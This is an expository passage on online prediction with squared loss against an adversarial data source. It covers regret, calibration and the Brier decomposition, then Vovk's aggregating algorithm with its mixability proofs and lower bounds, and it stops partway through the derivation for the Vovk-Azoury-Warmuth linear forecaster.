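# Online squared-loss prediction against an adversary, and how its regret bounds produce calibrated forecasts

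## What does it mean to predict well when an adversary picks the data?

In online prediction with squared loss, a forecaster predicts a sequence of numbers one at a time, sees the true value after each prediction, and incurs a loss equal to the square of its error. Classical statistics treats such a sequence as the output of a random process and uses past values to estimate that process. Online theory makes no assumption about the source of the data, which may be a random process, a deterministic mechanism, or an opponent who picks each value to make the forecaster's error large. Its guarantees must therefore hold for every sequence.

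Without a model of the data, "predicting well" needs a new definition, and the field uses two. The first is based on *regret*, the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rule in some fixed collection. The second compares forecasts with observed frequencies. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain. Neither small regret nor calibration guarantees the other, and much of the theory concerns how to get from small regret to calibration.

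### The game and the regret

Vovk, in *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* (1997), set the problem out as a game between a learner and Nature. With the players renamed forecaster and adversary, round $t$ runs as follows:

1. The adversary shows a covariate $x_t$.
2. The forecaster announces a prediction $p_t$.
3. The adversary reveals the label $y_t$.
4. The forecaster pays the squared loss $(p_t-y_t)^2$.

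The covariate, or context, is the information the forecaster has before predicting, such as the morning's air pressure or the day of the week. Vovk assumes only that the labels lie in a bounded interval, and acknowledges that assuming so little is a disadvantage when the forecaster knows something about the random process that generates the data. We can rescale the labels to lie between 0 and 1.

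Worst-case total loss is a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts against an adversary, because a forecaster can minimize it by ignoring the covariates and the past. Suppose that the labels are binary and that the adversary, having seen $p_t$, reveals 1 whenever $p_t\le 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. Every forecaster then loses at least 1/4 in each round. A forecaster who always predicts 1/2 loses exactly 1/4 in each round on every binary sequence, so no forecaster has a smaller worst-case total loss.

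Regret avoids this by moving the baseline with the data. Fix a *comparator class* $\mathcal F$, a set of rules $f$ that map covariates to predictions. After $T$ rounds the forecaster's *external regret* is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mathcal F)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f(x_t)-y_t)^2 .$$

The second sum is the loss of the best single rule in $\mathcal F$ in hindsight, which nobody can identify until the data are in. To keep regret small, the forecaster has to do nearly as well as that rule, so it may do badly only when every rule in $\mathcal F$ does badly. When the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average excess loss per round goes to zero. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, describe the class as the place where prior belief enters. The forecaster makes no assumption about how the data arise, but somebody still has to guess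 what sort of rule might work. If $\mathcal F$ is chosen poorly, small regret is easy to achieve but doesn't mean the forecasts are good.

Defining regret as a difference in losses, rather than a ratio, also matters. Earlier analyses of gradient descent bounded the forecaster's loss by about twice that of the best linear rule. Vovk points out that this bound is weak when the labels follow a linear relation plus noise. The best rule's loss then grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound allows the forecaster's excess loss to grow in proportion to $T$ too.

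An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence before play begins, possibly with full knowledge of the forecaster's algorithm, while an *adaptive* one reacts to the forecaster's past predictions. The distinction matters only when the forecaster randomises, because an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out every prediction in advance. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction*, assume an oblivious adversary for simplicity and remark that their results extend to adaptive ones.

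Regret loses some of its meaning under this extension, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* for a related game in which a player picks actions. Regret evaluates the best alternative on the losses that the adversary chose in response to the player's actual moves. Had the player followed the alternative, the adversary might have responded differently. In their example, the adversary punishes one particular opening move with the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does next. A player who makes that move has zero regret, because every alternative looks equally bad from then on, even though a different opening would have led to no loss. The objection matters little for forecasts of rain, which does not respond to them, but more for forecasts of prices or elections, which can.

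### Calibration

The statistician Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), treated calibration as a criterion for judging a long run of weather forecasts: collect the days on which the forecast probability of rain was close to some value, and look at how often it rained on them. For binary labels the definition is easy to make exact. Group the rounds by what the forecaster said. The *level set*, or *bin*, of a value $v$ contains all rounds with $p_t=v$. Let $n(v)$ be the number of rounds in it and $\bar y(v)$ the fraction of them with label 1. The *ℓ2 calibration error* is

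$$\mathrm{Cal}_2=\sum_v n(v)\,\bigl(v-\bar y(v)\bigr)^2 .$$

Many papers use the ℓ1 version, which sums $n(v)\,|v-\bar y(v)|$. The ℓ1 error is at least $\mathrm{Cal}_2$ and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at most $\sqrt{T\cdot \mathrm{Cal}_2}$, so if either error is small relative to $T$, so is the other. Both definitions assume that the forecaster repeats forecasts. If it never announces the same number twice, each bin holds a single round and the bin's frequency is 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to restrict forecasts to a grid $0,\tfrac1N,\tfrac2N,\dots,1$.

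Calibrated forecasts are useful because people can act on them without first learning how to correct for the forecaster's errors. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. Locals may have learned from experience that "40%" there means "take an umbrella". The traveller has no such experience, but if the forecasts are calibrated, a personal rule such as "umbrella above 70%" works immediately and again on the next visit. The paper also describes a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its uncalibrated forecasting model suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the team unlearned the habit.

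Foster and Hart's later paper *Proper Calibeating* (2026) makes the connection to decisions exact. Suppose someone treats each forecast as the true probability and picks the best action for it. Their regret is what they would have gained by using, for each forecast value, the action best suited to the frequency that actually occurred. The paper shows that this regret equals a calibration score computed with a loss function derived from the person's utilities.

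### Splitting the squared error

Squared loss and calibration are linked by an identity that takes a few lines to prove. Within the bin of value $v$, write each error as

$$y_t-v=\bigl(y_t-\bar y(v)\bigr)+\bigl(\bar y(v)-v\bigr).$$

Square this and sum over the bin. The cross term is $2(\bar y(v)-v)$ times the sum of the deviations $y_t-\bar y(v)$, and deviations from an average sum to zero. That leaves

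$$\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}(y_t-v)^2=\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}\bigl(y_t-\bar y(v)\bigr)^2+n(v)\bigl(\bar y(v)-v\bigr)^2 .$$

For binary labels the first term on the right is $n(v)\,\bar y(v)(1-\bar y(v))$. Adding up the bins gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2=\underbrace{\sum_v n(v)\,\bar y(v)\bigl(1-\bar y(v)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement}}+\underbrace{\sum_v n(v)\bigl(v-\bar y(v)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} .$$

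Dividing by $T$ turns the left side into the *Brier score*, the standard measure of probability forecasts since 1950, and the terms on the right into the refinement and calibration scores. Foster and Hart trace the decomposition to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), and extend it to every proper scoring rule, meaning any loss for which the true probability is the best forecast.

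Refinement depends only on how the forecaster sorts rounds into bins. It is low when the rounds in each bin have similar outcomes, which requires knowledge of the weather. Calibration error depends on whether each bin's forecast matches the average outcome in that bin.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the difference between being calibrated and recognizing a pattern with an example where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on exactly half of the 50% days. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, has noticed the pattern but is miscalibrated, since it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

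| Forecast on odd / even days | Refinement score | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 75% / 25% | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The uncalibrated third forecaster's Brier score is a quarter of the calibrated second one's. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, and that calibration alone cannot identify an expert. Regret can also show that the 50% forecaster lacks expertise, provided that the comparator class is rich enough. Against constant forecasts only, that forecaster has zero regret. If the covariate is the day's number and the class also includes the rule "1 on odd days, 0 on even days", the forecaster's regret rises to $T/4$.

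A forecaster can just as easily have small regret without being calibrated. In *Calibration via Regression*, Foster and Kakade consider a sequence with a constant covariate and labels that are 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. On this sequence, common online regression algorithms predict roughly the average of the past labels. That average stays at 0 through the first half, then rises towards 1/2 while every label is 1. Its total loss is about $T/4$, the same as that of the best constant, so it has almost no regret against constants. But its forecasts fall short of the labels by about $0.35\,T$ in total, and nearly all of its loss is calibration error.

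### Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster who does not randomise cannot guarantee calibration, because an adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every bin below 50% then contains only rainy days, and every other bin only dry ones. In each bin the forecast differs from the observed frequency of rain by at least 1/2, so the ℓ2 calibration error is at least $T/4$. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), a reply to Dawid, contains an early impossibility result of this kind.

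Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that randomisation reverses the outcome. If the forecaster may draw its forecast at random, it can make its expected calibration error per round as small as it likes on any sequence. The adversary may be adaptive and may know the forecaster's algorithm. The standard condition, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) state it in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, is that the adversary sees everything except the forecaster's randomisation. In the rain example, the rain-maker would have to choose the weather knowing the odds of each possible announcement but not which one will be made.

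A simple case shows why it helps that the adversary doesn't know the forecaster's random draw. Suppose that so far it has rained too often on the "40%" days and too seldom on the "41%" days. The forecaster randomises between 40% and 41%, with weights that make the two past gaps cancel. Rain would worsen the record of the 40% bin and improve that of the 41% bin, and a dry day would do the reverse. In expectation the effects nearly offset each other whether or not it rains, leaving a remainder of the order of the grid spacing. Such a pair of neighbouring bins always exists unless some bin has no gap, because frequencies cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. Foster and Hart call the general principle *forecast-hedging*, and observe that "forecasting" is really a misnomer, since the procedure only repairs the track record and predicts nothing about tomorrow.

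This also yields a rate. Foster and Hart prove a bound which, on a grid of spacing $1/N$, keeps the expected ℓ2 calibration error below

$$\frac{T}{N^2}+(N+1)(\ln T+1).$$

A finer grid shrinks the first term but increases the second, because it spreads the rounds over more bins. Choosing $N$ near $T^{1/3}$ balances them and gives an error of about $T^{1/3}$, up to a logarithm. The inequality between the two errors then bounds the ℓ1 error by about $T^{2/3}$. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), that exponent was the best known upper bound from the time of Foster and Vohra's work until 2025.

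Keeping regret small under squared loss requires no such randomness. Because the loss is convex, a forecaster who announces the average of its intended random draw never does worse in expectation than one who announces the draw. But a procedure that randomizes only to keep its past forecasts calibrated does not need covariates, and its forecasts may be as uninformative as always saying 50%. The theory therefore studies how small a forecaster can keep its regret for a given comparator class and kind of adversary. It also studies how to use a low-regret algorithm to produce calibrated forecasts, since the running average shows that small regret does not guarantee calibration.

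The decomposition already contains a hint about the second question. Refinement is the lowest squared loss that the forecaster could have reached by relabelling its bins in hindsight. The calibration error is therefore itself a regret,

$$\mathrm{Cal}_2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2-\min_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\phi(p_t)-y_t)^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all functions from old labels to new ones. The comparators here are rules that take the forecaster's own announcement as their covariate. Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, use a relative of this identity to turn squared-loss regret algorithms into forecasters that satisfy multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration that also takes the covariates into account.

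## How does Vovk's aggregating algorithm compete with the best of many rules?

The simplest comparator class is a list of $N$ rules that each predict a number between 0 and 1. A forecaster can keep its regret against this class below a constant that depends on $N$ but not on the number of rounds. Copying whichever rule has the smallest total loss so far does not guarantee this. Suppose one rule always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the adversary always reveals the opposite of the current leader's prediction. The forecaster then loses 1 in every round, while each rule is wrong only about half the time, so the regret after $T$ rounds is about $T/2$.

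The *aggregating algorithm*, which Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1990, combines all the rules in every round. It gives each rule a weight that shrinks exponentially with the rule's past loss, then picks a single prediction that keeps the loss within a guaranteed bound whichever label the adversary reveals. Researchers usually call the rules "experts" because they can be any source of predictions.

### The algorithm

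Fix a *learning rate* $\eta>0$, which controls how quickly a rule loses weight, and give every rule the initial weight $w_1(f)=1/N$. In round $t$ the forecaster does the following:

1. After seeing $x_t$, it computes the prediction $f(x_t)$ of every rule.
2. For each of the labels $y=0$ and $y=1$, it computes the *generalised prediction*
$$g_t(y)=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}w_t(f)\,e^{-\eta(f(x_t)-y)^2}.$$
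3. It announces
$$p_t=\frac12+\frac{g_t(0)-g_t(1)}2 .$$
4. When $y_t$ arrives, it multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta(f(x_t)-y_t)^2}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

A rule's weight is therefore proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is its total loss so far. $g_t(y)$ is a kind of average of the losses that the rules would incur if the label were $y$. It never exceeds the ordinary weighted average, because the exponential gives more weight to the rules with small losses.

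Step 3, the *substitution rule*, turns the two numbers, $g_t(0)$ and $g_t(1)$, into a prediction using only their difference. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor shifts both numbers by the same amount, so the forecaster can skip the rescaling in step 4, as Zhdanov and Kalnishkan observe in *Universal Algorithms for Probability Forecasting*.

The weights can also be interpreted as Bayesian posterior probabilities. The factor in step 4 is proportional to a Gaussian density with variance $1/(2\eta)$, so a statistician who believed that the labels were one rule's predictions plus Gaussian noise of that variance would assign the rules these weights. The algorithm's guarantee holds even if that belief is false.

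For an example, take two rules that ignore the covariate and always predict 0.2 and 0.8. Let $\eta=2$ and let the labels be 1, 1, 0. In the first round the weights are equal and the forecaster predicts 1/2. The label is 1, so the rules lose 0.64 and 0.04. Their weights shrink by the factors $e^{-1.28}\approx0.278$ and $e^{-0.08}\approx0.923$, and rescaling gives 0.231 and 0.769. The remaining rounds follow in the same way:

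| Round | Weights of 0.2 / 0.8 | $g_t(0)$ | $g_t(1)$ | Prediction | Label | Loss | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.231 / 0.769 | 0.425 | 0.128 | 0.648 | 1 | 0.124 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 0.083 / 0.917 | 0.552 | 0.070 | 0.741 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.203 |

The regret falls in the third round because the forecaster's prediction of 0.741 is closer to the label than the leading rule's 0.8. If the third label had been 1, the regret would have risen to 0.321. In every row, the forecaster's loss is slightly below the value of $g_t$ for the label that occurred. In the last row, for example, the loss is 0.549 and the value of $g_t$ is 0.552. The regret bound depends on this inequality holding in every round.

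### Why a safe prediction always exists

For binary labels, the forecaster needs a $p$ that satisfies both

$$p^2\le g_t(0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)^2\le g_t(1).$$

If any such $p$ exists, the substitution rule gives one. Since $p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1$, the rule's prediction $p_t$ leaves the same margin in both inequalities. Suppose some other number $q$ satisfies both. Then $p_t$ is closer than $q$ to one of the two labels, so it satisfies the inequality for that label. Because the margins are equal, it satisfies the other inequality too.

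The loss function and the learning rate determine whether a safe prediction exists. A loss $\ell(p,y)$ is *$\eta$-mixable* if, for every set of predictions and every choice of weights, a single prediction $p$ satisfies $\ell(p,y)\le g(y)$ for every label $y$, where $g$ is now defined with $\ell$ in place of the squared error.

Squared loss on $[0,1]$ is mixable for every $\eta$ up to 2 and for none above. To see why, plot each prediction $p$ as the point

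$$\bigl(e^{-\eta p^2},\;e^{-\eta(1-p)^2}\bigr).$$

The first coordinate is large when $p$ does well on label 0, and the second is large when it does well on label 1. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves up and to the left along a falling curve. The weighted average of the rules' points is $(e^{-\eta g(0)}, e^{-\eta g(1)})$. A prediction is safe if its point is at least as large as this average in both coordinates. If the curve bulges outward everywhere, every weighted average lies on or below it, so a safe prediction exists. If the curve bends inward somewhere, the average of two nearby points on that stretch lies above it, and no prediction is safe for that average.

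The slope of the curve at $p$ is

$$-\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{\eta(2p-1)} .$$

The curve bulges outward if its steepness falls as $p$ increases. The logarithm of the steepness has derivative

$$2\eta-\frac1{p(1-p)} ,$$

and $1/(p(1-p))$ is never less than 4, the value it takes at $p=1/2$. The derivative is thus never positive when $\eta\le2$, while for larger $\eta$ the curve bends inward around $p=1/2$.

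This argument covers only the labels 0 and 1, but the same prediction is safe for every label in between. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, proved this extension for squared loss, and Zhdanov and Kalnishkan give a version of it. A prediction $p$ is safe for $y$ when

$$\sum_f w(f)\,e^{-\eta[(f-y)^2-(p-y)^2]}\le1 .$$

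The $y^2$ terms inside the square brackets cancel, which leaves an expression linear in $y$, so the left side is convex in $y$. A convex function that is at most 1 at both ends of an interval is at most 1 throughout it.

For labels and predictions in an interval $[a,b]$, the largest allowable learning rate is $2/(b-a)^2$. Constants also vary between papers because some halve the squared loss and others double it.

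### The bound

The regret bound now takes a few lines. Let $L_t(f)$ be the total loss of rule $f$ after $t$ rounds, and let

$$W_t=\frac1N\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(f)} ,$$

so that $W_1=1$. Since $w_t(f)=e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(f)}/(N W_t)$, inserting the label that occurred into the generalised prediction gives

$$g_t(y_t)=-\frac1\eta\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} .$$

The forecaster's loss in round $t$ is at most this. When we add up the rounds, each $W_t$ between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. This leaves

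$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\le-\frac1\eta\ln W_{T+1} .$$

The sum in $W_{T+1}$ is at least as large as any one of its terms, so $W_{T+1}\ge\frac1N e^{-\eta L_T(f)}$ for every rule $f$. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\le L_T(f)+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

The largest allowable learning rate, $\eta=2$, gives the smallest bound. The regret is then at most $(\ln N)/2$ on every sequence, after any number of rounds, and the forecaster does not need to know $T$. In the example with two rules, the bound is about 0.347 and the regret peaked at 0.294.

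No algorithm can guarantee less. Haussler and colleagues proved this for large $N$ and $T$ with an adversary who chooses labels at random, and a fair coin is enough to recover the constant. If every label is a coin toss, the forecaster's best prediction is 1/2, which loses 1/4 per round. Let each rule predict $\tfrac12+\delta$ or $\tfrac12-\delta$, also by coin toss. A rule's loss in a round is then $\tfrac14+\delta^2$ plus or minus $\delta$. Over $T$ rounds its total loss is roughly normal, with a mean of $T/4+T\delta^2$ and a standard deviation of $\delta\sqrt T$. The luckiest of $N$ rules falls about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean, so the forecaster's expected regret is about

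$$\delta\sqrt{2T\ln N}-T\delta^2 .$$

The worst $\delta$ for the forecaster is $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, at which this equals $(\ln N)/2$.

*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) presents a theorem by Chris Watkins that extends the lower bound to every $N$. Suppose a forecaster could guarantee a regret of at most $a$ against any $N$ rules. It could then handle $N^2$ rules by splitting them into $N$ groups of $N$, aggregating each group, and aggregating the $N$ results, for a total regret of at most $2a$. Repeating this gives at most $ma$ for $N^m$ rules. If $a$ were less than $(\ln N)/2$, this guarantee would contradict the lower bound for large classes once $m$ was large enough.

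### The plain weighted average

A simpler forecaster keeps the same weights but predicts the weighted average $\sum_f w_t(f)f(x_t)$. This prediction is safe if the loss is *$\eta$-exp-concave*, meaning that $e^{-\eta\ell(p,y)}$ is a concave function of $p$ for every label $y$. By Jensen's inequality, this function's value at the weighted average is at least the weighted average of its values at the individual predictions $f(x_t)$, so the weighted average satisfies the mixability condition. Every exp-concave loss is therefore mixable at the same learning rate.

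For squared loss, the second derivative of $e^{-\eta(p-y)^2}$ in $p$ has the same sign as $2\eta(p-y)^2-1$. The error can be as large as 1, so the function is concave on the whole interval only if $\eta\le1/2$. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a regret of at most $2\ln N$, four times the bound for the substitution rule. With 100 rules, the two bounds are about 9.2 and 2.3. Both are small compared with the loss of 250 from predicting 1/2 for 1,000 rounds of binary labels.

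Raising the learning rate to 2 does not work unless the prediction also changes. Haussler and colleagues show that at this rate no function of the weighted average is always safe. The forecaster also has to know how much the rules disagree. If a single rule holds all the weight and predicts 0.1, the only safe prediction is 0.1. If a rule predicting 0 has weight 0.9 and a rule predicting 1 has weight 0.1, the weighted average is again 0.1, but the safe predictions run from about 0.132 to 0.213, and the substitution rule picks 0.146.

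A method with a weaker guarantee may still forecast just as well in practice. Vovk and Zhdanov compared the two methods on betting odds, using bookmakers as the rules and converting their odds into probabilities. The data covered 6,473 English football matches with eight bookmakers and 10,087 tennis matches with four. Football has three outcomes (home win, draw, away win), so they used the Brier loss, which sums the squared errors over all outcomes. With two outcomes, the Brier loss is twice the squared loss used above, so the optimal bound becomes $\ln N$. They proved that the same bound holds for any finite number of outcomes.

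On both data sets the aggregating algorithm stayed close to the best bookmaker, even though some bookmakers were poor. On the football data, the weighted average's largest regret was bigger than the aggregating algorithm's but well within the optimal bound of $\ln 8\approx2.1$, although the weighted average is only guaranteed to keep its regret within 11.1. On the tennis data, its largest regret was about twice the aggregating algorithm's and exceeded the optimal bound of $\ln 4\approx1.4$. Two data sets are too few to tell which method forecasts better, but the tennis result shows that the weighted average can exceed the optimal bound even when no adversary chooses the data.

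### What the curvature changes

Without curvature, the best possible regret grows with the number of rounds. Take the absolute loss $|p-y|$, which is convex but not mixable. The forecaster can still predict the weighted average, and convexity ensures that its loss is at most the weighted average of the rules' losses. But that average can be larger than $g_t(y_t)$. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits the gap to $\eta/8$. The rest of the proof is the same, and the regret is at most

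$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}8 .$$

As the learning rate grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$, but to use this rate the forecaster must know $T$ in advance or adjust $\eta$ along the way. With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 152, compared with 2.3 for squared loss. The curvature of squared loss removes the gap of $\eta/8$, so the learning rate can stay fixed.

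The coin-toss adversary shows that this growth is unavoidable under absolute loss, where every prediction has an expected loss of 1/2 against a fair coin. Rules that predict 0 or 1 at random therefore do as well on average as a rule that always predicts 1/2, and the luckiest of $N$ such rules finishes about $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ ahead. But under squared loss, a rule whose predictions differ from 1/2 by $\delta$ loses an extra $\delta^2$ per round on average. Over a long game the luckiest rule gains an advantage only if its $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, and its expected lead stops growing with $T$.

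Haussler and colleagues found that nearly all the usual losses fall into one of these two classes, with a best possible regret of order $\ln N$ or at least of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. They also constructed an artificial loss that neither of their theorems covers. Kalnishkan and Vyugin showed that regret can grow more slowly than $T$ exactly when the loss satisfies a form of convexity weaker than mixability. For bounded losses that satisfy it, they obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$. The same split appears in *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to correct the forecasts of $N$ outside forecasters. Competing with all of them at once adds a term of order $\ln N$ for mixable losses and $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for bounded losses in general.

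### Why adversarial covariates do no harm

The algorithm and the proof use the covariate $x_t$ only through the rules' predictions $f(x_t)$. The proof works for any predictions between 0 and 1, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the covariates. Haussler and colleagues let the adversary choose the predictions directly and get the same bound. Difficult covariates may increase the losses of every rule and the forecaster, but the forecaster's total loss still exceeds the best rule's by at most $(\ln N)/2$.

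For the same reason, the rules need not be fixed functions. A rule may be another learning algorithm, a person, or a method that consults the other rules, as long as it gives its prediction before the forecaster must announce one. The grouping argument in Watkins's theorem depends on this because it uses the output of one aggregating algorithm as a rule for another.

The algorithm is deterministic, so an adversary gains nothing by adapting to its predictions. Vovk (2001) stresses in *Competitive On‐line Statistics* that such regret bounds always hold, not just on average or with high probability.

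This robustness makes the algorithm useful as part of larger ones. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who sees a covariate chosen by an adversary, picks an action, and observes only the loss of that action, possibly after a delay. The learner estimates the losses using the weighted-average forecaster with $\eta=1/18$. The paper assumes that one of the $N$ rules gives the true expected loss of every action. The total expected squared distance between the estimates and the true expected losses is then at most $36\ln N$, whatever the number of rounds.

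Their learner also needs estimates that change slowly, because it has to act on old ones while feedback is delayed. Levy and colleagues measure the change in each round by the largest change in the estimate over all covariates and actions, and prove that the squares of these changes add up to at most $2\ln N$ in expectation. Small regret alone does not ensure such stability. They show that with a delay of just one round, some regression methods with zero regret leave the learner with regret proportional to $T$.

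### From a list of rules to a continuum

Doubling the number of rules raises the regret bound by only $(\ln2)/2\approx0.35$, but it doubles the work in each round. With a million rules, the regret is at most 6.9, but the forecaster has to evaluate all of them before every prediction. For an infinite class, such as all constants or all linear functions of the covariate, the bound $(\ln N)/2$ is infinite and so gives no guarantee.

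A *prior*, meaning a choice of unequal initial weights $\pi(f)$ that sum to 1, removes the second difficulty. In the proof, $\pi(f)$ takes the place of $1/N$, and the regret against rule $f$ becomes at most

$$\frac12\ln\frac1{\pi(f)} .$$

The regret bound is thus smaller for rules given more prior weight. A poor choice of weights adds little to the bound, since a rule with a prior weight of one in a million still has a bound of only 6.9. Unequal weights also allow the class to be an infinite list. If the $k$-th rule has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the weights sum to 1 and the regret against the $k$-th rule is less than $\ln(k+1)$. This bound increases with $k$, so no single constant covers the whole list.

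When the rules form a continuum, each one may have a prior probability of zero, and the last step of the proof no longer works. The step before it still does, with an integral in place of the sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\le-\frac12\ln\int e^{-2L_T(f)}\,\pi(df).$$

The integral is large enough to give a useful regret bound if many rules do nearly as well as the best one. If rules with combined prior probability $m$ each have a total loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's, the regret is at most $\varepsilon+\tfrac12\ln(1/m)$.

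Consider all constants between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The best constant in hindsight is the average label $\bar y$, and any other constant $c$ loses exactly $T(c-\bar y)^2$ more. Constants within $1/\sqrt T$ of $\bar y$ therefore lose at most 1 more, and their prior probability is at least $1/\sqrt T$. The regret is at most

$$1+\tfrac14\ln T ,$$

or about 3.3 after 10,000 rounds. The bound now depends on the number of rounds, but only logarithmically.

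The forecaster still has to compute the integrals in its predictions. For linear rules, Vovk's 1997 paper uses a Gaussian prior, which gives these integrals a closed form. The forecaster can therefore compete with infinitely many rules without evaluating each one.

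## What regret is possible against linear rules and richer classes?

A linear rule predicts $\theta\cdot x_t$, where the covariate $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ coefficients. A forecaster can keep its regret against all such rules to about $d\ln T$, provided that neither the covariates nor the coefficients are too large. The method that achieves this is the *Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster*, which predicts

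$$p_t=x_t\cdot A_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}y_sx_s,\qquad A_t=aI+\sum_{s\le t}x_sx_s^{\top}.$$

Here $a>0$ is a constant that the forecaster chooses, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the $d\times d$ matrix $A_t$ measures how large the covariates have been in each direction. The labels now lie between $-Y$ and $Y$, which keeps the formulas symmetric. Subtracting 1/2 from labels between 0 and 1 puts them in this form, with $Y=1/2$.

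### The aggregating algorithm with a Gaussian prior

Vovk obtained the formula by running the aggregating algorithm on all linear rules at once. The rule with coefficients $\theta$ gets an initial weight proportional to $e^{-\eta a\|\theta\|^2}$, a bell curve centred on the rule that always predicts 0. The labels span an interval of length $2Y$, so the largest allowable learning rate is $\eta=1/(2Y^2)$, and the substitution rule becomes

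$$p_t=\frac{g_t(-Y)-g_t(Y)}{4Y}.$$

To find the generalised prediction $g_t(y)$, the forecaster integrates over all $\theta$ the exponential of $-\eta$ times

$$a\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{s<t}(\theta\cdot x_s-y_s)^2+(\theta\cdot x_t-y)^2 .$$

This is a quadratic function of $\theta$, so the integrand is a Gaussian curve. Its width depends on $A_t$ but not on $y$, so changing $y$ affects the integral only through the height of the peak, which is where the quadratic is smallest. With $b_t=\sum_{s\le t}y_sx_s$, this gives

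$$g_t(y)=\text{const}+y^2-(b_{t-1}+yx_t)^{\top}A_t^{-1}(b_{t-1}+yx_t).$$

All terms in $g_t(-Y)-g_t(Y)$ cancel except the cross terms, which add up to $4Y\,x_t\cdot A_t^{-1}b_{t-1}$. Dividing by $4Y$ gives the forecaster's formula, which does not depend on $Y$, so the forecaster can be run without knowing the range of the labels.

The regret bound comes from the inequality for a continuum of rules, which limits the forecaster's total loss to $-\frac1\eta\ln\int e^{-\eta L_T(\theta)}\,\pi(d\theta)$. This integral is Gaussian too, and its value turns the inequality into

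$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\le\min_\theta\bigl\{L_T(\theta)+a\|\theta\|^2\bigr\}+Y^2\ln\det(A_T/a).$$

The regret against any $\theta$ is therefore at most $a\|\theta\|^2+Y^2\ln\det(A_T/a)$. This derivation has a gap, because the earlier argument for safe predictions relies on the assumption that every rule predicts within the range of the labels, and a linear rule may not. A direct proof avoids the assumption and shows how much each round adds to the regret.

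### Ridge regression with an imaginary label

*Ridge regression* predicts with the $\theta$ that minimises the sum of past squared losses plus the penalty $a\|\theta\|^2$. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster minimises the same sum plus $(\theta\cdot x_t)^2$, the loss $\theta$ would incur in the current round if the label were 0. Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018) define the forecaster this way in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem* and call it "non-linear" ridge regression. Its prediction is not a linear function of $x_t$, because $A_t$ also depends on $x_t$.

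For the direct proof, let $M_t$ be the minimum over $\theta$ of $a\|\theta\|^2+L_t(\theta)$, so that $M_0=0$. Let

$$h_t=x_t\cdot A_t^{-1}x_t .$$

Statisticians call this number the *leverage* of $x_t$. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when $x_t$ is much larger than the earlier covariates in some direction. Since $M_t=\sum_{s\le t}y_s^2-b_t^{\top}A_t^{-1}b_t$, expanding the square and applying the standard formula for updating an inverse matrix gives

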